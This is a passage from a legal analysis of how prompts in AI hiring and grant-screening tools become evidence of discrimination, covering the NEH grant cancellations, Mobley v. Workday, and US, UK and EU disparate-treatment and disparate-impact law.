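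Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law.

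The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review published audits more closely, including through demonstrations of the tools and checks of system documentation. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

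That position may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. An inspector who asks for a demonstration could also ask which prompt was running when the audited decisions were made, and the published summary may not include that information even if it meets every requirement of the law.

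## When the prompt is evidence of intentional discrimination

People who sue over intentional discrimination usually have to infer it from circumstances, because employers rarely write down that they want to exclude anyone. A prompt can provide written evidence of that intent. In May 2026, a federal court in New York relied partly on a prompt in American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities, a case about cancelled grants.

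### What the officials asked ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated how closely each related to DEI and similar subjects. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Judge Colleen McMahon notes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that neither had any experience administering grants.

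Fox used ChatGPT to recheck grants that NEH staff had marked "N/A". He submitted each grant's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He ran this prompt on 1,162 descriptions, according to the exhibit list published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs. Neither official read the grant applications. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

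The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and the prompt did not define DEI, which left ChatGPT to decide what counted. It answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit, for recordings of Boston Pops concerts and for an edition of the laws of classical Rome. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, its explanation summarised the project and added "#DEI".

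Other answers referred directly to race, religion or sex. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Its answer was also yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas. McMahon attributed that difference to race. The two projects also differed in other ways, so an auditor would want to change only the ethnic group in one description and run each version repeatedly.

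Fox copied the explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know ChatGPT had written them, and he objected to cancelling grants where the rationale showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. In early April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. It had labelled 1,057 of them as DEI, and cancelled the rest because they dated from the Biden administration.

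### How the prompt came to light

The cancellation letters cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. When scholars and their associations sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, and none described the selection criteria or the use of AI.

In December 2025 McMahon ordered a wider search that included DOGE's files. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and two NEH officials under oath. The plaintiffs posted videos of that testimony online. McMahon ordered them to take the videos down but lifted that order in March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

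The plaintiffs had already won a temporary order on free-speech grounds without the new documents, but they added their equal-protection claims only after seeing from the documents how the officials had chosen the grants. A rejected job applicant would face the same difficulty in bringing a discrimination claim, because a standard rejection email reveals nothing about the prompt.

### Why the court attributed the answers to the government

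The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge McMahon rejected this because officials had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes", and compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief.

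Fox's testimony made attribution easier. He agreed that the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race", and said he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI did not discriminate by race.

That testimony also makes ChatGPT's explanations more useful as evidence. McMahon took them to show that ChatGPT had classified hundreds of grants solely because of race, sex or another protected trait. As discussed earlier, a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its answer. But because the officials adopted those reasons as their own, the explanations are good evidence of why the government cancelled the grants.

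Intent is harder to attribute when an employer buys a screening tool with a hidden prompt template. The employer still makes the hiring decision and is responsible for it, but a discriminatory line in the vendor's template is evidence of the vendor's intent. To use the line as evidence of the employer's intent, an applicant would need to show that the employer knew about it or asked for it.

### Two constitutional claims from one prompt

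The free-speech claim depended on viewpoint discrimination. McMahon found that NEH grants support the recipients' own speech, not the government's. A new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants, but it cannot withdraw existing grants to punish a viewpoint. The government relied on Supreme Court cases upholding limits on public funding, but Congress had set the limits in those cases. Here, by contrast, Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture.

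It made no difference to this claim whether ChatGPT had applied the DEI label correctly. The officials cancelled grants because they believed the projects expressed a disfavoured view, so the whaling museum had as good a claim as a project actually about DEI. McMahon also held that cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration violated the First Amendment.

The equal-protection claim required evidence that the government had classified grants by race, sex or another protected characteristic. McMahon relied on ChatGPT's explanations, Fox's testimony and a list of search terms, including "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay", that Fox had used before turning to ChatGPT. The government must show that any classification by race, ethnicity, national origin or religion is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The tests for sex and sexual orientation are somewhat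 less strict. The judge found that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test, because a project's focus on Black or Jewish people has no bearing on its merit or on whether it wastes money.

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that the user "explicitly asked the chatbot to discriminate" and calls the exchange a kind of smoking gun that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. That description is fair for the viewpoint claim but overstated for the race claim. The prompt did not mention race, and it would have been ambiguous without the answers, the search terms and the testimony.

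### How far the ruling reaches

The equal-protection reasoning in this case does not transfer directly to lawsuits over hiring tools. The constitutional rules in the case bind the government, while private employers are subject to statutes such as Title VII, which have their own tests. The officials also classified grants by the subject of the project, not by the grant holder's race or sex, so a White historian could lose funding for a book on Black history. An applicant who sues over a hiring tool normally complains about treatment based on the applicant's own characteristics.

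Fox typed his question into ChatGPT rather than writing a system prompt, but he reused the same wording for every grant, much as a vendor's template would. More importantly, the plaintiffs knew who wrote the prompt and could question him about it, whereas a system prompt may have had a dozen editors, none of whom remembers adding a particular line.

The ruling comes from one trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still listed as ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon also held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The Second Circuit could uphold the result on that ground alone, without addressing ChatGPT.

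### An age limit written into software

An earlier employment case involved a much plainer instruction. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women 55 or over and men 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the facts.

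According to the EEOC, one applicant discovered the rule by applying a second time with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details. Only the second application led to an interview. This single matched pair could be persuasive because an age limit in ordinary code gives the same result every time. An applicant testing a language model would need to repeat the comparison many times.

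The alleged rule also named the characteristic and specified the penalty. The closest equivalent in a prompt is the earlier example, "Deduct ten points if the applicant is a woman."

### What the lines of the recruiting prompt would prove

Most prompts are less explicit. Under Title VII, an applicant needs to show only that race, sex, religion or national origin was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also contributed. For age, the Supreme Court held in 2009 that applicants must show the decision would have been different if not for their age. An employer can discriminate intentionally without hostility. In 1991 the Court held that a battery maker had explicitly discriminated by sex when it barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, although the company said it wanted to protect their future children.

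The table applies US federal law and the UK's Equality Act to the six lines of the invented recruiting prompt.

| Line | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer recent graduates | Evidence of a preference for younger people, especially if a manager's messages say so | Probably indirect age discrimination, or direct if the employer used it to select younger people; the employer may try to justify either |
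| Score culture fit from 1 to 10 | Little on its own; more if someone explained what "fit" meant | Much the same |
| Native-level English | Possible evidence of national-origin discrimination if the job does not need it | Probably indirect race discrimination; closer to direct if "native" refers to where someone was born |
| Treat employment gaps as a risk | A neutral rule, so little evidence of intent | Possible indirect sex discrimination or unfavourable treatment arising from disability |
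| Between equals, prefer the candidate who adds diversity | Strong evidence of disparate treatment if "diversity" means race or sex | Direct discrimination unless the employer meets the conditions for positive action |
| Ignore race, sex and age | Evidence of good intentions, but not a defence | Not a defence |

People could still apply the employment-gap line in an intentionally discriminatory way. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not allow one hiring policy for women and another for men, in a case about a company that refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers. If a recruiter tells the tool to disregard a father's year at home but not a mother's, that instruction is much stronger evidence of intentional discrimination than the original line.

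The diversity line creates the most legal risk of the six for a U.S. employer. Title VII protects everyone, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups do not face a higher standard of proof. Under EEOC guidance from March 2025, an interest in diversity does not justify a decision based on race or sex. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allowed some voluntary plans to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs, but a vague sentence in a prompt does not qualify as one.

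The employer could answer that "diversity" meant experience in different industries. Messages from the person who wrote the instruction might show what the writer meant, and the auditor can test whether the model breaks ties by name or by career history. If the model uses names and the log shows that a tiebreak decided who got an interview, the applicant has evidence of both the instruction and its use.

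UK law allows a tie-break in limited circumstances. Under section 159 of the Equality Act, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group over an equally qualified one if the preference is a proportionate response. But the employer must not have a policy of favouring that group, and a standing instruction in a prompt looks very much like one. The employer must also form a reasonable view about disadvantage or under-representation, and can't leave that to the model.

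Employers can use positive action to choose among candidates only if the candidates really are equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified and then used positive action to choose among them. A screening tool that gives half its applicants the same score could create the same problem.

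A discriminatory line in a prompt can matter even if it did not change the model's output. A rejected applicant who would have received the same score without the line has a weak claim based on that score. But the line is evidence of what its author wanted, and that person may also have made the final choice between candidates. An instruction such as "Ignore race, sex and age" may help a US employer resist punitive damages, which depend on the employer's state of mind, but it does not excuse a discriminatory decision.

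### Where a statute requires intent

Written instructions matter more when unequal outcomes are not enough to prove a violation. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company has 60 days after notice to correct a violation.

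Suppose a Texas employer's tool advances 70% of men and 40% of women. Those rates may support a claim under other employment laws, but the attorney general would also need evidence of intent to prove a violation of this Act. An instruction in the prompt such as "Deduct ten points if the applicant is a woman" would be excellent evidence. An edit history might also help if it showed that a manager added the employment-gap line after complaining about mothers on the team.

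The Act applies to both developers and deployers, so it matters who wrote the instruction. If a vendor hid the deduction in its template, that would be evidence of the vendor's intent, but an employer that had never seen it could deny having any. That denial would be much weaker if the employer had found the deduction and kept using the tool.

Some federal claims also require proof of intent. One example is a claim under section 1981, which bans race discrimination in contracts. The law applies to hiring and does not cap damages. Two federal appeals courts have also held that outside applicants cannot sue over disparate impact under the main federal age discrimination statute. In the states those courts cover, an older applicant may therefore need evidence of intent, such as a prompt that says "Prefer recent graduates", to support a federal claim.

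### When nobody intended the difference

The hardest case is a neutral prompt used with a model whose decisions are influenced by applicants' names. Suppose the employer's criteria cover only programming skills and the vendor's template is also neutral, but matched pairs show that the model advances applicants with White-sounding names more often. Nobody wanted that result or knew about it until the audit.

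This is arguably disparate treatment under US law. In 1978 the Supreme Court's "simple test" for sex discrimination was whether the employer would have treated the person differently but for that person's sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Court described this but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. A matched pair does almost exactly that, although a name can also suggest class or nationality.

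The requirement of intent is an obstacle to this argument. The employers in those cases knew they were treating people differently. One charged women more for their pensions, and others fired people for being gay or transgender. In 2009 the Court repeated that a disparate-treatment claim requires "a discriminatory intent or motive". An employer can be liable when a biased supervisor influences someone else's decision, but that rule applies only if a person has the discriminatory motive. In July 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims of intentional discrimination against a maker of screening software in Mobley v. Workday, but allowed disparate-impact claims to continue.

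Scholars have proposed different ways to handle this gap. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst argued that most unintentional discrimination by algorithms would have to be challenged as disparate impact, and that even those claims might fail. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Kim argued that Title VII's ban on "classifying" applicants in harmful ways could apply directly to biased algorithms. Under current case law, a US court would probably not find disparate treatment if the prompt was neutral and the employer did not know about the gap.

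After an audit, an employer can no longer claim it didn't know about the prompt's effect. In the invented record described earlier, the employer rejected applicant A-0417 four days after the auditor reported that the prompt disadvantaged applicants with Black-sounding names. The employer could cite a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Massachusetts's preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The Court held that intent means acting "because of" an effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. But Massachusetts applied the same rule to men and women, whereas this tool can give different answers to the same application depending on the applicant's name. Knowingly keeping the tool therefore looks more like keeping a racial rule, and that argument gets stronger the longer the employer delays fixing it.

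An individual applicant also has to connect the general gap to their own rejection. In the earlier worked example, the tool rejected 570 of the 1,000 Black-named applications and advanced the White-named version of only 90 of those, so most of the rejected applicants would have been rejected under either name. Some of the 90 also reflect the model's ordinary inconsistency. A claimant's strongest evidence would be a test that runs their own résumé many times under both kinds of name in the same version of the tool.

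### The UK and EU answer

In British law, by contrast, direct discrimination does not require intent. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), the council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. British courts also accept that a decision-maker can discriminate directly without realising it, if race significantly influenced the decision.

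EU law is similar. The Court of Justice held in 1990 that an employer can be liable for direct discrimination without being at fault. In 2015, it considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in mainly Roma districts, and much lower elsewhere. The Court said this could be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons connected with ethnic origin.

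*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) applies this reasoning to software and argues that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. A direct claim can rest on a criterion so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using it amounts to using the characteristic, as with pension age in the swimming case. It can also rest on the reasons behind a decision, including human prejudice that the software has absorbed.

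Both routes are difficult to apply when a language model responds to names. British courts usually expect a proxy to correspond exactly to the protected characteristic, and names do not correspond exactly to race. In cases on unconscious bias, courts examine a person's mental processes, and it is unclear what they should examine instead when a model produced the score. *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (Hacker, 2018) expects direct discrimination by algorithms to be rare and most cases to be indirect.

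Software can discriminate without anyone setting out to write a biased program, as an older case shows. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program designed to copy its staff's past choices of applicants. The program lowered the scores of women and people with non-European names, and in 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated. Investigators could find those deductions in the program, but a language model has no line of code that sets such a deduction.

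The invented tool's behavior seems better described as direct discrimination if the gap persists across many names and the auditor has ruled out class and other explanations. A human recruiter who unconsciously marked down the same names would be discriminating directly, and it would be odd if automating the task changed that. The category matters because an employer could argue that the tool was a proportionate way to find good engineers only if the claim were one of indirect discrimination.

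The burden of proof may decide many of these cases. Under section 136 of the Equality Act, once a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer has to show that it did not discriminate. EU law has a similar rule, and in 1989 the Court of Justice applied the same approach in a case about women's pay at a Danish employer whose pay system was too opaque to understand. An employer faced with a solid set of matched pairs would have to prove that race played no part in the scores. A neutral prompt will help little if neither the employer nor the vendor can explain why the scores changed with the names.

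## How test results count in claims about unequal outcomes

An applicant may still have a claim over unequal results even without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. In the United States this is a disparate-impact claim, and Title VII has set out its steps since a 1991 amendment. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then justify the practice as job-related. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

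A prompt audit can supply evidence at every step, and either side can use it.

### Naming the practice

The statute requires an applicant to identify a "particular employment practice", so "the software rejected me" may be too general. A hiring tool can apply a dozen criteria when only one of them causes the disparity. Unless the elements of the process cannot be separated for analysis, the applicant may not challenge it as a whole.

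Ablation can show which of these situations applies. If deleting "Treat employment gaps as a risk" closes most of the gap between men and women, that line is the practice. If the gap closes only when several lines are deleted together, the applicant has a good argument for treating the whole prompt as one practice.

Applicants rarely see the prompt before they sue. The Office of Legal Counsel says in its June 2026 memorandum that applicants must name the specific practice in their complaint, with facts suggesting that it caused the disparity. Read strictly, this rule would require applicants to have something like an ablation result before they had any right to see the prompt.

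Good overall figures do not protect an employer from a claim that one step in its selection process discriminates. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it. By the same reasoning, a prompt line that favours "diversity" when candidates are equally qualified does not excuse another line that screens people out earlier in the process. However, the test in Teal was a pass-or-fail barrier, and it is less clear that the ruling covers a line that only lowers a score by a few points.

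### Showing that real applicants lost out

Matched pairs show how a tool treats the applications in the test, but a disparate-impact claim is about the people who actually applied, whose applications can differ a good deal from the test ones.

Suppose an auditor builds the pairs from applications near the cut-off and finds that the White-named versions advance 4 percentage points more often than the Black-named ones. If only 30 of the 150 Black applicants were near the cut-off, that gap means about one fewer of them advanced, which lowers the selection rate for all 150 by 0.8 points. No statistical test would detect that drop in the employer's own figures. The real effect may also differ from the test result because the applicants' names signal race less clearly than the test names did, or because a recruiter overruled the tool.

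The error can run the other way too, since name swaps would miss the disparity that the employment-gap rule causes.

Courts therefore usually start with selection rates for actual applicants, and many look for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations. In the employment-gap example, where the tool advanced 180 of 200 men and 140 of 200 women, the difference is five standard deviations, but the rates alone do not show what caused it.

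The best way to connect test results to the actual applicants is to rerun their applications. If the employer kept them and the model is still available, an auditor can put all 400 through the same prompt without the employment-gap line. Suppose 196 men and 188 women now advance. The difference in advancement rates has fallen from 20 percentage points to 4, so the line accounts for about 16 of the original 20 points. The rerun also identifies the 48 women who would have advanced without the line, though the auditor should repeat it several times in case some of them advanced by chance.

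Some disability claims do not need group figures. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability". An applicant whose employment gap came from cancer treatment could rely on a rerun of a single application.

### Justifying the criterion

Once the applicant shows a disparity, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII does not define either phrase.

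Under the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to withdraw in part, an employer does this through a validation study. The study may show that scores predict job performance (criterion-related validity), that the test samples the work (content validity), or that it measures a trait the job requires (construct validity). "Experience reviewing other people's code" could plausibly meet the content validity standard, because backend engineers review code. An employer can't validate "culture fit" until someone defines it, and would then have to show that the model applies that definition.

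Audit results can mislead in claims about unequal outcomes because audits and the law use overlapping vocabulary. The "criterion validity" that Castleman and colleagues measured shows only how well a tool follows a list of qualifications. A tool could score 0.96 on this measure and still fail a legal challenge if the listed qualifications had little to do with the work.

The Office of Legal Counsel would make this step much easier for employers. In its view, selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related, and a practice fails only if it is irrational or arbitrary. On that reading, the employment-gap line would be easy to justify, since a long absence might mean rusty skills. The Office's memorandum makes an exception for racial diversity, which it says can never be a business necessity, so an employer could not use this reading to defend the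 line preferring diversity.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which puts the burden of persuasion on the employer at this step. Presuming that the practice is job-related comes close to shifting that burden back to the applicant. Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies object to the presumption in a reply described in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They also point out that the memorandum relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

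### Offering a better prompt

If the employer justifies the line in the prompt, the applicant has to produce an alternative. This used to be expensive because an applicant who objected to a written exam, for example, might need experts to design another exam and show that it worked. A rewritten prompt takes an afternoon to draft and a few thousand requests to test.

The test has to show that an alternative produces less disparity and is equally effective, and equal effectiveness is harder to show. In the invented retest described earlier, the line "confident in technical debates" nearly closed the racial gap, but the tool became one percentage point less likely to score the better applicant higher. An applicant would call the two versions equally effective. An employer relying on the Office of Legal Counsel would reply that an alternative does not count if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably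 debatable". The employer could also point out that the new wording opened a gap against women.

The alternative also counts only if the employer refuses to adopt it. An audit file that lists rejected rewrites of the prompt, with their results, may show such a refusal. If one of those rewrites was as accurate as the deployed prompt and had half the disparity, the employer will need a good explanation for not using it.

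### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing these claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It directs every agency to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact rules, and it gave the Attorney General and the EEOC 45 days to review their pending cases.

The EEOC followed in September 2025 with a memorandum on closing its disparate-impact charges and giving the people who filed them letters that allow them to sue on their own. The memorandum has been challenged in a lawsuit, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), from June, says the agency "will not commence, develop, or continue to pursue litigation advancing disparate impact claims".

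In its memorandum the same month, the Justice Department argued mainly that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It would keep disparate impact only as a way of exposing practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. Such opinions do not bind courts, though executive agencies generally follow them. Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion neither changes Title VII nor removes private plaintiffs' right to sue.

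Private plaintiffs therefore do almost all the enforcement of this part of the law. An applicant still has to file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 180 or 300 days depending on the state, and then has 90 days to sue after receiving the agency's right-to-sue notice. If a disparate-impact claim under Title VII succeeds, the court can award back pay and order the employer to offer the job and change the practice, but it cannot award compensatory or punitive damages. Few rejected applicants would find a lawyer to take an individual case for those remedies, so these cases tend to be group actions.

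The Office of Legal Counsel expressly does not extend its position to age claims, because the Constitution treats age classifications less strictly than racial ones. Employers also have an easier defence than under Title VII, since they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An instruction to "prefer recent graduates" would still be difficult to defend, because it is hard to name a skill that the graduation date measures better than the rest of the résumé does.

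### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software is mainly about age. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Employers that used Workday's platform had rejected more than a hundred of his applications. Four other plaintiffs over 40 later joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers turned them down almost every time without an interview.

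Mobley alleges that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Workday did not employ anyone in the case or decide to hire them, and he does not allege that it did, but the federal statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional hiring function, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance, rather than having it apply their criteria in a rote way, as a spreadsheet filter might. A language model told to "score culture fit" seems to fall on Workday's side of that distinction, because the instruction leaves the phrase open to interpretation by the model.

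The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency relied on its own guidance about hiring algorithms, which it later deleted.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the number of potential members in the millions. According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court found the applicants similar enough because the plaintiffs had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday can ask the court to reconsider after the parties exchange evidence.

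No ruling in the case has depended on a prompt, but in a similar case an ablation could determine whether applicants can continue suing as a group. Applicants to hundreds of employers have the same complaint if the gap comes from the vendor's shared template, but different complaints if it comes from what each employer typed in.

In January 2026 Workday argued that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree, but that the California district court where Mobley sued rejected that position in 2017. Judge Lin refused to dismiss the age claim. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing writes that Lin's order of 6 March had little effect.

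Workday also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. Lin called the argument "odd" at a hearing because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of all 50 states (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026 she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The rulings decide who may sue and over what, but not whether Workday's software discriminates.

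### California's six factors

California's regulations on automated hiring make anti-bias testing "or similar proactive efforts", or the lack of them, relevant evidence in any discrimination claim under the regulations. Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes the six factors: the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the effort, its results, and the response to those results.

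Here is how the invented audit of the culture-fit line would fare:

| Factor | What the audit file shows |
|---|---|
| Quality | Matched pairs built from past applications, with the analysis fixed in advance |
| Efficacy | Enough pairs to confirm a gap, but too few to measure the line's share of it well |
| Recency | Finished on 30 October 2026, on the criteria then in force |
| Scope | Black-named and White-named applicants for one post; no test of sex, age or disability |
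| Results | A 4-point gap against Black-named applicants |
| Response | New criteria 11 days after the finding, with a retest two weeks later |

The employer would want to use this file in court to defend against a race discrimination claim from December. The file would be of little use against an older applicant's age discrimination claim, because nobody tested for age. An applicant rejected after the finding but before the criteria changed would also want to show the file to the court.

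Lawyers read the rule differently. Waddell and colleagues say in their summary that the regulations require testing, whereas CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* says they do not. Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* describes testing as an affirmative defence, which could defeat a claim even if the applicant's facts are right. The quoted words support CalChamber, because they make testing relevant to a claim or defence but do not require it or guarantee that a good test will win the case. Employers still face strong practical pressure to test, as reflected in the title of Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*.

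### Four other states

New Jersey, Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut have each taken a different approach.

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under its Law Against Discrimination, and they cover automated hiring tools. An employer must show that a practice with unequal effects is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. The defence fails if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. This standard is much stricter than the one in the Justice Department's memorandum. Under state guidance, an employer can be liable even if another company built the tool, so a New Jersey employer has good reason to ask its vendor for ablation results.

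Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in recruitment, hiring and other decisions. It separately prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An auditor in Illinois should look for any line in the prompt about where applicants live, such as a preference for people near the office, and check whether the employer or the model is using addresses as a proxy for race. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI in these decisions.

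Colorado has moved away from regulating outcomes through its AI law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The legislature replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, focuses on notice, explanations of adverse decisions, and a chance to correct errors and request human review. It leaves the state's ordinary discrimination law in place. The explanations could help a rejected applicant identify which practice to challenge.

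Connecticut's 2026 AI legislation is closer to California's regulations. An employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by saying an automated tool made the decision, and the state's human rights commission or a court can take evidence of anti-bias testing into account when considering the complaint.

The federal government may challenge some of these laws. The 2025 executive order told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, or whether those rules have constitutional defects. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so employers have to comply unless a court blocks the statute or Congress overrides it.

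### Shifting the burden in the UK and the EU

Under British and EU law, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the claimant has established an initial case, so much depends on what counts as an initial case.

In Madarassy v Nomura (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a difference in status and a difference in treatment show only the possibility of discrimination, so a Black claimant who lost out to a White candidate needs further evidence. Matched-pair tests on the version of the prompt used when the claimant was rejected could provide it. They also supply the comparison that British law requires, with a person whose circumstances are materially the same apart from race.

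Claimants have to obtain this evidence, and an employer's silence only sometimes helps them. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice for a job with a German company, which rejected her without an interview and would not tell her whom it had hired. The EU Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to that information, but that a complete refusal to disclose anything could count towards her initial case. In Efobi v Royal Mail (2021), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that claimants must prove their initial facts, and that a tribunal need not draw conclusions from an employer's failure to call the decision-makers as witnesses. An employer's refusal to produce the prompt may therefore help a claimant, but it is not a reliable basis for a case.

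Test results can count most in claims of indirect discrimination. In Essop v Home Office (2017), minority candidates passed a civil service exam at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody could say why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the exam put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage, but they did not have to explain its cause. An applicant can likewise challenge a line in a prompt without explaining what happens inside the model.

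The Equality Act covers a practice that "puts, or would put" a group at a disadvantage, and EU law has similar wording. A tribunal therefore has more reason to consider a controlled test on invented applications than an American court has under Title VII, which requires a practice that "causes" a disparity. The claimant must still connect the test to real conditions, including the type of applicants and the cut-off score.

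The evidence an employer needs in reply depends on the claim. To answer a claim of direct race discrimination, it must show that race played no part in the decision, so evidence that merit was the main reason is not enough. It could run the claimant's own application 50 times under each of several names. If the tool rejects the application every time, the name probably made no difference. Evidence that the vendor trains its staff in equality would be much weaker.

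In Britain and the EU, an employer facing an indirect discrimination claim has to show that the line in its prompt was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. That will be difficult if its own audit includes a version that selected engineers just as well with half the disparity. A tested rewrite therefore helps a claimant more there than in the United States, where the applicant must prove that the alternative is equally effective.

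### What public bodies must be able to show

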